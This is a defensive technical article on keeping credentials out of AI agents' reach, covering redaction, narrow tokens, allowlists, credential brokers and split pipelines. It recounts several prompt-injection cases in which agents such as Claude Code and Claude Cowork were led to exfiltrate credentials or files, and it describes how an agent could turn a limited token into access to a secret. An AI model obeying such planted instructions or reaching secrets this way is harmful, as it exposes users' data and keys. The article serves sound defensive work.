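Attackers can practise where the victim can't see them. In a public repository, the workflow file is public too, so an attacker can copy it and run the same agent privately. Khan confirmed the weakness in Cline's agent on a copy of the repository. An attacker who has practised on a copy may need to post only one issue, so blocking accounts after three suspicious issues may not stop them.

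## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

The shop can't rely on its agent to resist every attack, so it's safer to give the agent no key, or only a short-lived one. The table lists the main defences, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning commits and redacting output | Leaks of recognisable secrets in the places it covers | Encoded secrets, images and every other channel |
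| Narrow permissions | Actions that the token doesn't allow | Theft of the token, and misuse of what it does allow |
| Short-lived tokens for a verified job | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Use before then, and attacks from inside the job |
| Network allowlist | Sending data to unlisted addresses | Sending data through a listed one |
| Credential broker | Theft of the key from the agent | Misuse of the calls that the broker makes for the agent |

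### Scanning and redaction

A scanner can check each commit before Git records it and reject any that contain a secret. The harness can also redact secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model. If the harness has the database password, `blue-kettle-42`, it can search for that exact text. But a script might print the password in Base64, a common encoding, as `Ymx1ZS1rZXR0bGUtNDI=`, and the search would miss it.

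Redaction protects only the channels it covers. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested a filter on private data, not keys, in 120 scenarios. The filter covered agents' messages to each other and their stored memory. It cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, but leaks to the outside stayed at about 8%. The task success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the information the filter removed.

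The study also found that pattern matching would miss 82% of all leaks. It would probably miss a smaller share of leaked keys, because an agent can paraphrase a customer's history but must reproduce a key exactly for it to work.

### Narrow permissions

The shop can limit what a token allows. An agent that answers questions about orders needs a database account that can read the orders table but not delete it.

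Agents often have much broader permissions than their tasks require. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access various defences leave to an agent, and compared them with two lists. The first list named the permitted tools, and the second also fixed every detail of each call. For the shop, the first might allow `issue_refund` for any order, while the second would allow only a refund of $18 on order 412. Every defence tested left more unnecessary access than the second list and less than the first. Even the defences that did best at allowing what each task needed left more than 40 times as much as the second list. However, the researchers wrote that list from the benchmark's correct answers, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

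Carefully limiting an agent's identity restricts only part of its reach if the agent can find other credentials in nearby files, logs and logged-in programs, as McDaniel points out in *AI Insider Threat* (2026).

Anthropic's deeper objection is that narrow scoping depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token. Suppose the shop gives its agent a token that can only open pull requests. The pipeline runs the tests in every pull request, and the agent writes those tests. If the runner holds the payment key at that point, the agent can write a test that prints it. The developer thinks the token is safe because nothing reaches customers until someone merges the change, but the tests run before the merge.

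The token worked as intended, but the developer missed a route from a harmless permission to a secret. The shared cache gave Cline's issue-sorting agent a similar route. A more capable model will probably find more of these routes. Narrow permissions are still worth having, because even a very capable model can't issue refunds with a token that doesn't allow them. But the developer still has to guess what the permitted actions can lead to.

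### Short-lived tokens for a verified job

The shop doesn't have to store a deployment token at all. Its cloud provider can issue a new one for each release:

1. The owner approves the release, and the release job starts on a runner.
2. GitHub gives the job a signed statement that names its repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks GitHub's signature and the shop's own rule, which accepts only the release workflow on the main branch.
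5. The provider returns a token that can update the shop's web service and expires in 15 minutes.

Engineers call this workload identity federation. Package registries have a similar method called trusted publishing, which removes the need for long-lived tokens like the one Cline lost. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that workload identity is a poor fit for developers' laptops.

An attacker can still control a verified job. If someone has planted a file in a cache that the release job uses, the job's identity is genuine, so the provider will issue the token.

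Fifteen minutes is also long enough for an automated attack. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacking agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and began copying data from a cloud key store within five minutes of starting. A 15-minute token leaked at a random moment in its life would have more than five minutes left in two cases out of three.

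### Network allowlists

An allowlist limits the agent to named network addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise that shows why this helps. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so it didn't look like an attack. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defences were to block the upload or keep the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

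But an agent can still leak data through a permitted address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The allowlist permitted the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic then added a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

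Anthropic now thinks of each allowed address as permission to use everything available there. GitHub's firewall failed to stop Comment and Control because the attack used an address that the firewall allowed.

A program may also be able to evade an allowlist by disguising where its data is going. Anthropic's sandbox software, for example, normally checks the address that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, according to the company's deployment guide.

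### Anthropic's two designs

Anthropic's Managed Agents originally kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal them. The attacker could then use a stolen token to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic replaced this with two designs, one for Git repositories and one for other tools.

For Git, the service connects the token when it creates the sandbox:

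1. It uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox.
2. It builds the token into Git's connection to the remote repository.
3. Claude runs `git pull` or `git push` without supplying a token.
4. Git uses the existing connection, and the remote repository accepts the request.

This keeps the token out of the conversation, but where the token is stored still matters. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents in live GitHub pipelines and found that a standard step for copying a repository had left a token in Git's settings, where the agent could read it. The paper didn't test Managed Agents. Anthropic says that code in its sandbox can't reach the tokens, but doesn't explain how the Git connection ensures this. A team that copies the design should search its own sandbox for the token.

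It should do so in the real pipeline, because simulations can miss this kind of problem. One well-known simulator predicted four of the 14 attack routes that worked in Isbarov and colleagues' live tests, and two others predicted none.

For other tools, Anthropic uses a credential broker. Pluto Security, a security company that reviewed the service, adds some of the details below.

1. The shop stores its payment key in a vault, an encrypted store that accepts secrets but never returns them to the shop or the agent.
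2. The shop links the vault to a new session.
3. Claude requests a tool call, such as looking up a payment.
4. The call goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, along with a token that identifies the session.
5. The proxy finds the right key by matching the address of the MCP server, and gets it from the vault.
6. The proxy calls the service and returns the result to Claude.

Neither Claude nor the harness receives the key. Pluto Security calls this the platform's strongest security property, but found that new agents had unrestricted network access by default. A misled agent could still send the shop's source code to a stranger.

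### What a broker needs to work

Brokers are now available in ordinary developer tools. In Docker's sandboxes, for example, the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the host machine replaces it with the real key. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that one optional setting sends the real token into the sandbox.

A vault by itself doesn't give the same protection. If a program fetches the payment key from a vault and puts it in an environment variable, the key is no longer in a settings file, but an agent that can read the program's environment can still read the key.

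The agent also has to use the broker for everything. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a gateway controls only the tools that go through it, so an agent with a separate shell may be able to bypass it. If all the keys are behind the gateway, the agent won't find them by doing so. Because most web traffic is encrypted, a proxy can't add a key to a request without first decrypting it. The shop can either set up that decryption or give the agent a special tool that sends its requests to the broker.

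In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's broker. They searched for keys in the agent's environment and files, and sent requests to outside services that return whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the secure result, and an authenticated request to GitHub worked without the agent's code holding a key. One other connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, though nothing leaked.

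Sixteen checks by a product's makers are weak evidence of its overall security. For instance, none of them covered whether a redirect could send the key to another address. Kenney and colleagues also acknowledge a broker's limits. On their own scale, where 25 is the highest risk, they judged that it lowered the risk of secrets being pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk of over-broad access only from 20 to 15.

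### The shop's deployment with and without a broker

Suppose the shop's agent handles releases, and the deployment token is permanent:

1. The runner starts the agent with the token in an environment variable called `DEPLOY_TOKEN`.
2. The agent runs `deploy --version 214`.
3. The deployment program reads the token and tells the cloud provider to replace the live version.

With a broker, the same release works differently:

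1. The agent asks the broker to release version 214 to 1% of traffic.
2. The broker checks that version 214 has passed its tests and that the owner has approved it.
3. The broker gets a 15-minute token from the cloud provider.
4. The broker starts the release and tells the agent whether it worked.

| What happens | Permanent token | Broker and 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A careless agent prints its environment | The token enters the transcript | The transcript contains no deployment token |
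| A misled agent posts everything it can read | A stranger can replace the shop's program from any computer | The stranger gets no token, but may get source code or customer data |
| A misled agent tries to release a bad version | The cloud provider accepts any version | The broker refuses unless the owner has approved that version |
| The token leaks from a deployment log | It works until someone revokes it | It works for 15 minutes at most |

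The 15-minute limit doesn't restrict an agent that is still under an attacker's influence, because the broker gets a new token for every approved request. The broker will also release a harmful version if the owner approves it without noticing the problem.

An agent can misuse other access in the same way. If it can issue refunds through the broker, a stranger could trick it into refunding orders without either of them seeing the payment key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design in healthcare, in which an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy but not the keys. The proxy therefore limits where requests can go, how large they are and how often the agent can make them. If the shop's broker allows 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each, the shop can lose at most $1,000 a day this way.

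These limits are also narrow permissions, so Anthropic's objection applies to them. But while a stolen key works from anywhere, an attacker using the broker has to go through it for each request, and the shop can see those requests and cut off access.

### Splitting a pipeline

Some agents have to read text from strangers, such as the one that answers the shop's public issues. The shop can split that workflow so that no job both reads a stranger's text and holds a secret:

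1. The reading job runs the agent, which reads the issue and writes its answer to a file. This job holds no secrets. Even the key that pays for the model is in a separate proxy.
2. The checking job runs an ordinary program, also without secrets, that accepts or rejects the file.
3. The posting job runs another ordinary program, which holds a GitHub token that can only label issues and comment on them. It reads the approved file but not the original issue.

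The file might look like this:

```
{
  "issue": 412,
  "label": "checkout",
  "reply": "Which browser were you using?"
}
```

The checking job can require the issue number to match the issue that started the workflow, the label to be one of five, and the reply to be under 500 characters with no links. The posting job must then treat the reply only as text. If it inserted the reply into a shell command, a malicious reply could run code with access to the token.

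The number and label are now safe, but the reply can still be harmful. A stranger might get the agent to tell customers to email their passwords to a fake support address. Using fixed replies or having a person approve each reply would prevent this.

A split is harder when the agent's output is code, because no simple rule can tell good code from bad. The shop can run the tests in a job without secrets and have the owner review the change before any job with secrets runs it.

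GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a ready-made version called Agentic Workflows. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it, and the system stores its proposed changes until it finishes. Filters then limit the type and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove anything that looks like a secret. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that a second model, which has no permission to change anything, checks the output for leaks and malicious code. If it approves, separate jobs make the changes, each with only the permission it needs. Like the agent, the second model reads text that a stranger may have influenced, so it's a useful extra check but a poor substitute for keeping write access from the agent.

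Removing keys from the reading job doesn't protect other private data. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes an attack on an Agentic Workflow that had access to a private repository. The researchers used a public issue to get the agent to read the private code and publish it. The shop's reading job should have access only to material that anyone may see.

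### How many MCP servers still use permanent keys

These methods are far from universal. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) used a language model to read the documentation of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% used static keys or access tokens, which usually last a long time. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access, usually through a token that expires. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

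The model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers. Excluding those, about 14% of the servers that needed credentials used OAuth. The study also relied on documentation, so it doesn't show how people actually set up their servers.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how live servers check who is connecting to them. Of 7,973 servers, 41% had no check, 30% used OAuth and 29% used static keys. Most of the unprotected servers that they examined were demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. All 119 OAuth servers that they tested in depth had at least one flaw.

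The two OAuth figures can't show a trend because they measure different connections. *Exposed by Design* (2026) also looked at servers on the public internet and found OAuth on only 34 of 414, so the result depends heavily on which servers a study includes.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services don't support OAuth, so anyone connecting an agent to them has to supply a long-lived key. A broker can at least keep that key away from the agent.

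### Keys that can't leave the machine

Ganesan proposes replacing keys that can be copied with keys locked inside a security chip. Passkeys already work this way, but they need a person to act at each login. In the proposed design, a separate program on the agent's machine would use the chip to sign login requests. Each service would have its own key, and the harness would supply the service's address so that the model couldn't choose a false one. A person would first sign a list of permitted services and actions, and the list would have an expiry date. Risky actions, such as publishing a package, would need fresh approval on that person's phone.

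An attacker could no longer steal a key and use it from another computer, but a misled agent could still do anything on the permitted list. Most desktop operating systems also can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so malware on the same machine might request one. If approvals were frequent, users could start clicking through them as carelessly as they do permission prompts. Services would have to agree to accept these logins, and as of November 2026, Ganesan hadn't built a full version.

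### Replacing a key after a leak

If the payment key leaks despite all this, the shop has to make it useless:

1. Create a new key and give it to the live service.
2. Place a test order to check that the new key works.
3. Revoke the old key, then try to use it and make sure that the payment company rejects it.
4. Search the payment company's records for anything the old key did after it leaked.
5. Look for other access that an attacker may have created, such as a second key.

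The test in step 3 would catch a mistake like Cline's deletion of the wrong token. Following the steps in this order avoids interrupting sales, but it leaves the old key working during the first two steps. If that key is already public, the shop should revoke it first and accept a short outage.

Many organisations never finish this process. In 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them on public GitHub. Of those found in 2022, 64% still worked, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If the groups are comparable, most keys that get replaced are replaced within the first year or so, and the rest can remain usable for years. The figures cover only secrets that GitGuardian could test automatically, which excludes 46% of those it considers critical.

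GitGuardian explains that teams are afraid of breaking a live system. That fear is reasonable if nobody knows which programs use the key. With a broker, the shop has only one copy to replace, and every agent keeps working unchanged. Replacing the key every month would also test the process before an emergency.
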